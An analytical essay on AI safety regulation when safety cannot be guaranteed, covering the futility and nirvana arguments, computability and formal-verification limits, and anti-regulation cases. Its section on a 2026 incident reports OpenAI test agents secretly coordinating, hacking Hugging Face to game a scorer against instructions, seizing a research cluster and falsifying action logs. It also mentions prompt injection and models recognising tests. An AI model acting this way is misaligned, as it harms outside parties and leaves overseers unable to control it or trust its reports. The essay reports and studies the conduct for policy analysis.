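# Whether to regulate AI for safety when its safety cannot be guaranteed

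## The choice between regulating AI and doing nothing

AI safety regulation is law that aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which are developed by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nobody, including those companies, can currently guarantee that a frontier model will behave safely. A guarantee here means proof, or near-certainty, that a system will not cause a specified harm under any conditions it may meet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely, according to a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy. More than 100 experts worked on the report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to the launch notice, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts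 Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

Because the safety of AI systems cannot be guaranteed, some people conclude that safety laws are futile or do more harm than good. Others respond that imperfect laws still prevent some harm. A third group argues that nobody should build such systems until someone can show that they are safe.

### Washington in late 2026

*Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026), published by the news site Axios in September 2026, described a capital divided between "let 'er rip" and "hit the brakes". President Donald Trump wanted to build faster and regulate less, and he dismissed new safety warnings, saying "Whoever wins AI wins." Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks), pause advanced AI development and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison.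 Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were pursuing a much narrower plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Basu thought federal consensus was almost unimaginable that year and probably through early 2029. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) gave a similar account a day later.

Some of the pressure for restraint came from the industry. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if needed (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging companies to slow down because capabilities were outrunning safeguards, and other major developers backed him (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser,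 replied that the labs could slow themselves down without using Washington to force their competitors to do the same (Basu). When Amodei appealed to Congress again on 1 December, his proposals met a "chilly reception" outside his own company (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

Federal policy at that point was close to doing nothing. A June 2026 executive order had set up a voluntary scheme for laboratories to share models with federal evaluators, but its text ruled out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing, as a Hoover Institution paper explains. Ordinary law on fraud, negligence and defective products still applied. With Democrats due to take both chambers of Congress in January, Representative George Whitesides complained in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) that Washington too often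 framed the debate as "a false choice" between doing nothing and banning AI altogether.

### From "no guarantee" to "no point"

Whitesides is right, but there is an actual argument for doing nothing, and it deserves a proper answer. The South African columnist Ivo Vegter set it out with unusual directness in the Daily Friend (2026), while criticising his government's attempt at a national AI policy. Reduced to its steps, the argument runs:

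1. Language models produce their output by probability, so no instruction or filter fully fixes their behaviour in advance.
2. No developer can therefore guarantee that a model is safe, and better engineering will not change that.
3. Safety regulation demands this guarantee.
4. Safety regulation therefore demands the impossible, and is futile.

Even if the first two steps are true, the third is false of most of the rules legislators are considering. A company could comply fully with a duty to test its models and report the results while its models remained unsafe, because the duty concerns the company's conduct. Once the third step is corrected to describe real laws, the conclusion no longer follows without a premise that Vegter never states, that a rule is worth having only if it eliminates the risk. His aside about email spam relies on this premise. He writes that governments made spam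 illegal and asks whether it worked, expecting readers to answer no because spam still arrives. But he does not say how much spam would arrive without the law, which readers would need to know to judge whether it worked.

A little notation makes the gap plain. Let p₀ be the yearly probability of some harm without a rule and p₁ the probability with it. Let H be the size of the harm in money and C the yearly cost of the rule. On a simple expected-cost view the rule is worth having when

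(p₀ − p₁) × H > C.

In a hypothetical example, a rule cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent. The remaining risk is still too high to call safe, but the rule saves $500 million a year in expected damage and is worth having if it costs less than that. The lack of a guarantee means only that some risk remains under regulation. It does not establish whether regulation reduces the risk, or by how much.

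A better version of the futility argument claims that the rules in question hardly lower p₁. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) objects that recent US and EU efforts presume that scientific benchmarks can validate an AI system much as crash tests validate a car. If that presumption is false, passing a benchmark is weak evidence that a model is safe, and a law that relies on benchmarks may do little to reduce risk. This worry is serious, but it concerns particular rules, and evidence could confirm or refute it. It would still need to be argued for even if some other method could guarantee safety.

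Vegter separately objects that safety rules push companies to block legitimate speech and that they burden start-ups more than large firms. This objection bears on C and doesn't depend on the hidden premise. He also concedes that a good policy could "mitigate at least some of its risks", which is hard to reconcile with calling AI "unregulatable".

### Demsetz's objection

The economist Harold Demsetz gave this kind of mistake its usual name. In *Information and Efficiency*, Demsetz (1969) criticised what he called the nirvana approach to public policy, in which people find a gap between the ideal and the real and conclude that the real is inefficient. He preferred a "comparative institution approach", which compares workable arrangements with each other. In a passage reprinted by the blog Conversable Economist (2021), he accepts the ideal as a standard, provided that analysts measure every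 practical alternative against it.

Demsetz was criticizing Kenneth Arrow, who had argued in 1962 that free enterprise would invest too little in invention and that government or another nonprofit body should therefore finance it. Demsetz replied that Arrow had examined only the market. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) compares this to a skating judge who watches the first of two contestants and awards the prize to the second, unseen. Demsetz called this error the "grass is always greener" fallacy and added two more. The "free lunch" fallacy ignores what it costs to get closer to the ideal. Miners, for example, leave some iron ore in the ground because raising it costs too much, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason. The "people could be different" fallacy judges an institution against an ideal that would require people to behave better than they do.

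Economists have mostly used this argument against advocates of government intervention, and *Nirvana AI Governance* (Zhang, 2025) does the same for AI. Zhang's clearest example is a Chinese measure on generative AI. He interprets it as a zero-risk standard, so high that providers would respond by refusing to answer users. He also criticizes advocates who list the failings of AI companies and then assume, without checking, that a government with limited technical expertise would do better.

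The objection can equally be used to defend regulation. According to the Fraser Institute chapter, Demsetz did not dogmatically hold that free markets are preferable to some degree of intervention. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, in effect makes Demsetz's point in favour of regulation, although he describes himself as sceptical of AI regulation in general. Critics of two state bills on catastrophic AI risk had complained of vague terms, small enforcement budgets and penalties of the wrong size. Salib answers that such complaints would apply to "literally any law". In June 2025, he thought the realistic alternative to those bills was a worse law or none.

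An unregulated AI industry offers no guarantee of safety either. The lack of a guarantee, on which the futility argument rests, counts against every arrangement under which companies keep building frontier models, so it cannot by itself favour one such arrangement over another. Demsetz does not, however, supply the numbers needed to compare them. A mining company knows the price of ore, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate p₀ or p₁, so people who agree to compare real alternatives can still disagree badly about the result.

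### Four options

Not building a frontier model avoids the objection that no such model is guaranteed safe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and a co-author argue in the magazine Nautilus that the control problem, keeping an AI system under human direction, cannot be solved for AI that can improve its own abilities. They conclude that building superintelligence would be reckless. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* relies on the same work to dismiss current efforts to make human-level AI safe. Vegter and Yampolskiy start from nearly the same premise, but Vegter rejects the rules, while Yampolskiy opposes building the system at all.

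Yampolskiy's side has a stronger case for an all-or-nothing standard. If humanity could not recover from the harm, a small yearly risk accumulates. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one such disaster in fifty years is about 40 per cent. A rule that halves the yearly risk helps but leaves a large risk. Demsetz's question still applies to a ban, however. Other policies should be compared with a ban that governments could actually enforce, including the evasion and lost benefits it would bring.

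So there are at least four options.

- **No safety rules.** Government leaves safety to the companies and their customers, perhaps with voluntary testing. The Trump administration's policy came nearest to this.
- **Liability and defences.** The law places no special duties on AI models in advance. Companies pay for harm they cause, and government protects the things that an attacker might use or target. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, take a neighbouring view from the left, asking why legislators should panic when they could use existing laws.
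- **Rules that reduce harm.** The law accepts that development will continue and tries to lower the damage, without requiring that the damage fall to zero. The Thune–Klobuchar plan belongs here.
- **Prohibition.** The law forbids a class of system, as Sanders and Casar propose for superintelligence.

In practice, governments can combine these approaches. A country could ban superintelligence and only test less capable models, or require tests and also make companies liable. Amodei argues for slowing frontier AI development in democracies, but Newsweek reports that he has also publicly said he would accept a verifiable pause if it were "truly global" and included China.

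### The tools and the harms

The table lists the tools a government can use. Its entries for disclosure, audits and licensing follow *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford policy brief.

| Tool | What it requires | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers or users of a system publish information about its design, training data, performance or uses. A variant, registration, sends such information to a regulator. | Before and after release |
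| Testing | The developer or a government body tries the system out for dangerous abilities and failures. | Mostly before release |
| Audits | An auditor verifies that the system complies with a regulation, standard or accepted practice. | Before or after release |
| Licensing | A company obtains government approval before it develops or releases certain systems. | Before development or release |
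| Liability | Whoever is legally responsible for harm pays for it. | After harm |
| Pacing | Companies limit how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. | During development |
| Prohibition | Nobody may build or release a class of system, permanently or until stated conditions are met. | Before development or release |

The right tool depends on the type of harm. An accident is an unintended failure, such as flawed computer code or misleading medical advice. Misuse is the deliberate use of a system for crime, a cyberattack or work on a biological weapon. Loss of human control means that one or more AI systems operate beyond anyone's control, and regaining it may be expensive or worse, according to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report* by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The report classes loss of control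 as a malfunction and has a further category for systemic risks, such as effects on jobs, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute.

Ordinary accidents are frequent and mostly survivable, so a rule that prevents a third of them is clearly useful. Misuse depends on people as well as machines, and the best safeguard may lie outside the AI system. Guha and colleagues suggest that tighter regulation of the laboratories needed to make a bioweapon may address that danger more readily than rules on AI. The demand for a guarantee is hardest to dismiss for loss of control, because a single failure might be irreversible.

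### Where the positions part

Four questions divide the people who hold these positions, and each bears on a different part of the comparison between p₀, p₁ and C.

Imperfect safety rules might increase the total risk from AI instead of reducing it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model with two kinds of firm, one that creates a general-purpose AI and one that adapts it to a particular use. In the model, weak rules on only the adapting firm can lower safety, while adequate standards on both firms raise safety and performance above the unregulated level. This result shows that regulation can backfire, depending on how the rules are designed, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

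Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, thinks light-touch rules could meet the core concerns about AI without sacrificing innovation, and fears that the new Congress wants heavier regulation. Some of the lost innovation may come from regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules to their own advantage.

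The race argument is that a country or company that holds back loses its lead to less careful rivals, leaving the world no safer. If this is true, p₁ depends on what China does as well as on what Congress enacts.

Basu reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said he would put AI regulation to a vote "if we had the solution", and that he warned against rushing into rules Congress does not yet understand. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock accept that early rules may stifle innovation or lock in bad design, but think a government that waits for certainty may be too late to act usefully. They want governments to spend now on expertise, information and legal authority, and to put off most of the burdensome rules until the need for them is clear.

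## Why the safety of AI cannot yet be guaranteed

Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow. His statement leaves open whether a guarantee will ever be possible. People who call AI "hard to make safe" may mean any of three things, each of which would support a different policy: that a guarantee is impossible in principle, that present methods cannot supply one, or that safety is achievable but expensive.

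If it is impossible in principle to guarantee that AI is safe, a law that requires a guarantee before release is a permanent ban, and legislators should debate it as one. The alternative is to accept some risk and decide how much, as legislators do with aircraft and medicines.

If AI's safety cannot be guaranteed because present methods are inadequate, more time for research would be valuable. Governments could fund that research, slow development while it proceeds, or forbid the riskiest systems until it succeeds. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) start from the premise that nobody can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do or what harm will follow. They conclude that governments should be ready to act early and to revise their rules as they learn.

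If the main obstacle to safety is cost, the usual argument for regulation applies. A developer that spends months on safeguards may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a safety rule or liability can make both pay for safeguards.

The right answer may also depend on the harm. Engineers can already prove that some programs are free of certain kinds of bug, but nobody can prove that a chatbot will never contribute to a death.

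### The argument from computability

The case for impossibility in principle has a mathematical version, which Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, set out in a preprint that became a journal article in 2021. It builds on the halting problem. Some computer programs finish and others run for ever, and Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can always tell which. The argument then runs:

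1. Suppose that someone had a perfect harm checker. Given any program and any input, it always finishes and always answers correctly whether running the program would harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and does something harmful if T finishes.
3. The new program harms humans exactly when T finishes.
4. The checker's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether T finishes.
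5. This works for every T and every I, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Nobody can solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and that its input, the state of the world, could be arbitrarily complex. Under these assumptions, no procedure can decide correctly in every case whether to let the system act.

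The proof is sound, but it rules out only a checker that is right about every program. People can still check particular programs. The paper discusses "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. No general method can identify them, and about 40 programs in the five-state class remained unsolved when the paper appeared. In 2024, volunteers in the Busy Beaver Challenge settled that whole class with a computer-checked proof.

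A checker could also block any program whose safety it cannot decide. It would stop some harmless programs but never approve a harmful one. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out a checker that blocks every harmful program and lets every harmless one run. Designers can also write programs in a form that is easier to check. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro makes this reply in the discussion below Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay critical of his work. He writes that "we don't need to verify general software" because designers choose what to build.

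Alfonseca and colleagues accept that verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a system restricted enough to verify could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. They may be right, but this is a judgement about how much usefulness people must give up for safety, and the theorem does not establish it. A legislator can infer from the theorem that no regulator will ever have a method for certifying every possible AI program. The theorem gives no reason to forbid a system whose designers can show that it is safe, or to leave other systems unregulated.

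### Limits on robustness and explanation

The neural networks behind frontier models have mathematical difficulties of their own. In *Can We Rely on AI?*, Higham (2023) altered a photograph that an image-recognition network had correctly labelled a golden retriever. The change was too slight for the eye to notice, but the network then labelled the photograph a cabbage butterfly. Developers have proposed many defences against such alterations, but attackers have quickly broken most of them.

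Some of this vulnerability is unavoidable, at least under stated assumptions. One theorem in Higham's survey shows that networks of a fixed design, however developers train them, must in some cases be either inaccurate or unstable, meaning that a tiny change in the input greatly changes the output. Other theorems show that misleading inputs must exist when the data have very many dimensions, as an image with millions of pixels does. The butterfly example also casts doubt on tools meant to explain a network's decisions afterwards, since there is no valid explanation for seeing a butterfly in that picture.

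The theorems proving that misleading inputs exist depend on assumptions that engineers can try to avoid. For instance, natural photographs may vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. The theorems also don't show how often a system will encounter misleading inputs in use or how much damage would follow.

A draft of the EU's AI Act required high-risk systems to be technically robust, and a British policy paper set out similar principles. Higham thinks such goals are unachievable in a well-defined mathematical sense, but he does not conclude that regulation is futile. He asks lawmakers to define robustness, safety, explainability and AI itself in enough detail to withstand mathematical scrutiny, and to acknowledge the known limits of algorithms. This is good advice, because no developer can deliver robustness without qualification, but developers may be able to meet a requirement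 that specifies the disturbances and the tolerable failure rate. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the definition of harms and acceptable risks first among the gaps in British policy.

### The programme for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think a meaningful guarantee is achievable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper whose seventeen authors include Bengio and Omohundro, describes how to produce one. It begins with the weakness of testing, which can find failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Even if a driverless car covers a million miles without a failure, that is evidence of its safety only in conditions like those it met.

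The alternative has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what remains uncertain. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it will not. For a driverless car, the world model would cover roads, weather and other drivers, and the specification would cover collisions and traffic law.

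The resulting guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. Suppose that a proof covers n steps of the system's operation, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system will then meet its specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in ten thousand, this lower limit is about 90 per cent after 1,000 steps and about 37 per cent after 10,000. Even a correct proof can therefore leave considerable risk over a long period.

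Writing the specification is at least as difficult. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot never to give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it. The developer could instead forbid advice that the system "believes" to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. The developer might also use a simpler measure in place of harm, but a system that optimises strongly for that measure may score well on it while still giving harmful advice.

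Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. This last reply is weaker, because an attacker can succeed by predicting the world well enough to find one route that works, without being able to predict it well enough to guarantee that every route is blocked.

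*Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

### Proofs about code and proofs about the world

Dickson objects that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the dangers lie in the physical world. For example, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool guaranteed that bugs in the code would not cause a failure, but it did not guarantee the landing itself or even rule out a short circuit in the lander's computer. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

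For the most serious AI threats, he thinks an adequate world model is far off. To prove that a virus with a given DNA sequence is harmless, researchers would need to simulate years of its effects on a human body. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, which was simpler than a human cell. Researchers would also lack the data to start such a simulation. A team at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Even if someone proved that a DNA-making machine was safe, a buyer would still have to establish that the physical machine matched the one in the proof.

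One commenter replied that Dickson was attacking a more ambitious proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues had made. They had suggested DNA machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which does not require simulating a body. The reply is fair, though such a machine would protect only against pathogens that someone had specified.

Another commenter distinguished two tasks that are often both called making a program "safe". The first is to prove that the program does what its owner wants, even under attack, which is hard but looks possible with extensions of current techniques. It is much harder to prove that the program will never damage anything else, because a series of ordinary requests might set off an unknown bug in a distant server, and the proof would need to describe every such weakness in advance. Omohundro explained in the same discussion that he was concentrating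 on the more tractable task of securing software, cryptography and hardware against attack by AI.

### What cheaper proofs change

Omohundro also reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. AI has gone well beyond that. In 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that specialists had failed to prove for decades, and computers checked some of the proofs line by line.

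Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. People can therefore use a proof from an AI system they do not trust if the checker accepts it, which greatly reduces the work of verification. Verified software used to require so much specialist labour that engineers reserved it for a few critical uses, but it may now become common.

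Producing the specification and the world model has not become easier to the same degree. Unlike a mathematical conjecture, "this system will not seriously harm anyone" is not a precise statement, and a correct proof of the wrong statement would not protect anyone. Dickson predicted that AI would help with proving more than with modelling or specifying. Dalrymple and colleagues are more hopeful, and suggest that AI could propose specifications, criticise them and find cases in which two of them disagree. People would still have to decide which one expressed what they wanted. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another talk on FAR.AI's website, sensibly welcomes the use of AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on the safety of AI itself.

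### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act over many steps without supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, produced with Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

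OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and within days they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack.

The agents appear to have been trying to get a better test score. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were unintentionally impossible to complete by the required method, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. According to METR, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the agents could have received full marks without the attack.

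The instructions clearly limited the agents to the required method, and many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Redwood Research reports that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase joined in anyway. Some agents also falsified parts of the records of their own actions. The investigators found this in about 7 per cent of the records they examined, always on a small scale.

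The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. They later gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which calls the incident a "warning shot".

Clear instructions and technical isolation both failed during testing. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered them. The incident also illustrates the difficulty with world models, because the agents communicated through an internal service that nobody had set up for that purpose. A proof that they could not communicate would have been worthless if its model of OpenAI's network had left out this possibility.

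Better use of existing safeguards might have prevented the attack, which would make it partly a result of cost and care, not only of the limits of present methods. OpenAI acknowledges that it ran the tests with weaker safeguards than it applies to public products. One of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what that team had found. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

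The independent investigation cannot settle the point, because its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Making the risk small

Evidence from across the industry also suggests that safeguards help but are not completely reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that technical safeguards were improving but that people could still get around them, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*. One way is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read. IISD notes that misuse is especially hard to prevent and trace with open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Safety tests also provide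 weaker evidence because models are learning to tell them from real use, a finding that Fattahi (2026) highlights in a commentary also called *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) accepts that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero, but writes that "with the right choices, we can make them very small." He thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He adds that Anthropic would stop building AI if it believed nobody could do so safely.

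Developers' choices matter, since models from different companies misbehave at very different rates in the same tests. But Amodei (2026) does not think current practice is good enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* describes the Hugging Face attack as a problem for the whole industry and reports that similar, less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, equally out of line with its developers' intentions, could take over the entire internet. He thinks safety is achievable but will take time as well as money, and that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

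It is difficult to show that a risk has become "very small". If a system completes n independent test runs without a failure, a developer can be 95 per cent confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. To show with that confidence that a disaster would occur in fewer than one run in a million, the developer would need about three million clean runs under conditions that matched real use. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently than it would in real use. Developers can add other evidence, such as studies of a model's internal workings, but no agreed method turns that evidence into a probability of catastrophe. Amodei may be right about what careful developers can achieve, but he runs a company whose business depends on it, which is a good reason for outsiders to measure the risk.

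## The case for leaving AI unregulated

People who oppose safety rules for AI usually still want it to be subject to the law. *Counterpoint*, an opinion essay in the magazine Communications of the ACM, lists laws that already cover AI, including those on defective products, contracts and unfair business practices. The essay recommends "permissionless innovation", a policy under which companies may build and sell AI without asking anyone first, and the law mostly intervenes after something has gone wrong. It opposes the "precautionary principle", under which governments limit or ban a technology in advance because it might be dangerous.

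By 2026 this was close to the official view in Washington. The executive order of June 2026 aimed to promote innovation and reduce burdensome regulation, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). In September, President Trump called AI executives' requests for federal rules a "hoax" and said the country needed only a strong president, which it had "in spades" (Rozen, *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’*, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, thought market forces were enough and said, "We don't need any new laws, we don't need new regulations" (Huamani, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026).

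Supporters of this position make four main arguments: that safety rules will not work, that they will delay AI's benefits, that leading companies will use them to shut out rivals, and that they will let China take the lead in AI.

### Futility

Vegter's futility argument concerned the lack of a guarantee. A more practical version concerns enforcement:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology. Developers in many countries can build it, and anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it.
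2. The technology changes faster than governments can write and revise rules.
3. A rule works only if officials know whom it covers, can check that those people obey it, and can keep it up to date.
4. Safety rules for AI will therefore fail in practice.
5. A rule that fails still costs money, so governments should not adopt one.

The first premise is true of AI in general but much less true of frontier models. In September, the heads of most of the leading American developers sat at one table in the White House. David Sacks, who still advises Trump, called the industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic in a Bloomberg interview, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). If he is even roughly right, officials could easily identify the companies that matter most. Rules on those companies would not cover the copies of older models that people run on their own machines, but they would delay the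 spread of a dangerous ability. The value of that delay would depend on how well governments and companies used it to prepare.

The second premise is stronger. In *Rules for Robots*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, the economist James Broughel warns that regulators may not keep up with AI. He also fears that governments will make rules before they understand the problem or know that one exists, which a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency called "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rule-making. A law that named a particular benchmark could easily be out of date within a year. But a duty to hire an outside auditor or report serious incidents should stay relevant longer, because it does not depend on how current models work. Opponents of new rules also rely on courts, which are slow too.

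Broughel accepts that some regulation will be necessary where current law is inadequate and markets fail substantially. He also accepts that existential risks will probably need special and perhaps more aggressive treatment.

The Financial Times columnist Martin Wolf thinks AI is definitely dangerous and that "we should certainly try to regulate it", even though the attempt will probably fail. He made this argument in a June 2026 column, which the Irish Times ran as *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*. He draws on the historian Niall Ferguson, who sees two arms races, one among a few companies and the other between the United States and China. Ferguson thinks the US government leaves the companies alone largely because of the race with China, so controlling their competition would first require an agreement between the two countries. Wolf proposes something like a disarmament treaty.

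This sounds contradictory but need not be. Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds, V the net benefit if it does, and L the net loss if it fails. The attempt is worth making when

q × V > (1 − q) × L.

A policy with a one in ten chance of success is worth trying only if the benefit of success would be more than nine times the harm of failure. Treaty talks with China could easily pass this test, since failed talks would do little harm and a working treaty might prevent a catastrophe. A burdensome restriction that the United States adopted alone, in the hope that China would follow, might not pass it. Wolf's position is coherent for the treaty he proposes, but pessimists can't use it to justify every rule. His position also reveals a gap between the fourth and fifth premises of the futility argument, because a rule that will probably fail may still be worth trying.

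### Forgone benefits

*Counterpoint* makes this argument in some detail, with a line it attributes to Thomas Aquinas about a captain who would keep his ship in port for ever if his highest aim were to preserve it. In steps:

1. AI will bring large benefits, including better medicine, safer roads and economic growth.
2. Safety rules delay those benefits.
3. Some of the loss is permanent, because people who die while waiting for a treatment cannot use it when it arrives.
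4. Officials and voters see the victims of a product that regulators allowed, but not those of a product that regulators delayed, so they demand too much caution.
5. For most uses of AI, the benefits that rules delay are larger than the harms they prevent.
6. Governments should therefore let AI develop without special safety rules, at least by default.

The essay's first example is the US Food and Drug Administration's slow approval of misoprostol, an ulcer drug, which it blames for up to 15,000 deaths. Its main example is the driverless car. Human drivers killed about 40,000 people on American roads in 2016, and the essay cites an estimate that driverless cars could cut road deaths by up to 90 per cent. It also cites a model from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, in which a 5 per cent regulatory delay leads to 15,500 additional deaths and a 25 per cent delay leads to 112,400.

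These numbers show how much harm delay could do if driverless cars worked as well as their supporters hoped and if regulation was what held them back. Neither condition is certain. The essay itself mentions a 2017 poll in which more than half of Americans said they would refuse to ride in a driverless car, and such distrust slows adoption even without regulation. Safety rules might shorten the delay if they made people more willing to use the cars, but whether they would do so is an empirical question.

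The fourth premise is right, and people who design safety rules should take it seriously. But the people a safety rule saves are invisible too. Nobody can name the passenger who would have died if a car's brakes had not been inspected. The bias therefore works in both directions, and its net effect is hard to guess.

The strength of the argument from forgone benefits depends mostly on how long regulation delays them. Suppose that AI will eventually be worth $2 trillion a year and that a testing rule postpones all of this by one month, at a cost of about $170 billion. If the catastrophe it guards against would cost $20 trillion, the rule must lower the total chance of that catastrophe by a little over 0.8 percentage points to break even. A rule that postponed everything by a year would have to lower the chance by 10 points. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why forgone benefits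 are a serious objection to a long ban and a much weaker one to a few weeks of testing. Researchers have tried to measure how much regulation actually reduces innovation, and their results matter more here than hypothetical figures.

A safety rule confined to frontier models would not cover most products like the essay's examples, which include medical diagnosis, sorting restaurant photographs and virtual assistants. The essay allows for "targeted, limited, legal measures for truly hard problems", and mentions "existential threats" as a possible case for control. It also describes self-directing AI as far away, an assumption that no longer holds because AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 against their instructions. Someone who accepted every premise of the essay could still support safety rules for frontier models.

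### Capture

Companies seldom ask for more regulation, so people become suspicious when they do. Vice President JD Vance described AI companies as "begging the government to regulate them", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. The argument from regulatory capture offers an explanation:

1. The leading AI companies know more about the technology than any government and can spend the most on lobbying, so they will largely shape any safety rules.
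2. They gain from rules that burden smaller rivals more heavily, or that allow them to compete less with each other.
3. The rules will therefore protect the leading companies more than they protect the public.
4. Weaker competition raises prices, slows innovation and leaves a powerful technology in fewer hands.
5. The public is therefore better off without such rules.

The dispute in late 2026 centred on antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow down together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Critics who want more public oversight also criticised the request. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao,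 2026) calls it "a ruse", although it supports safety talks under a different structure.

Not every large company wants new rules, however. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, as did Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI developers need and could lose sales if they slowed down. Commercial interest can explain opposition to regulation as well as support for it. It is a reason to check each company's claims, but it doesn't show whether a rule is good.

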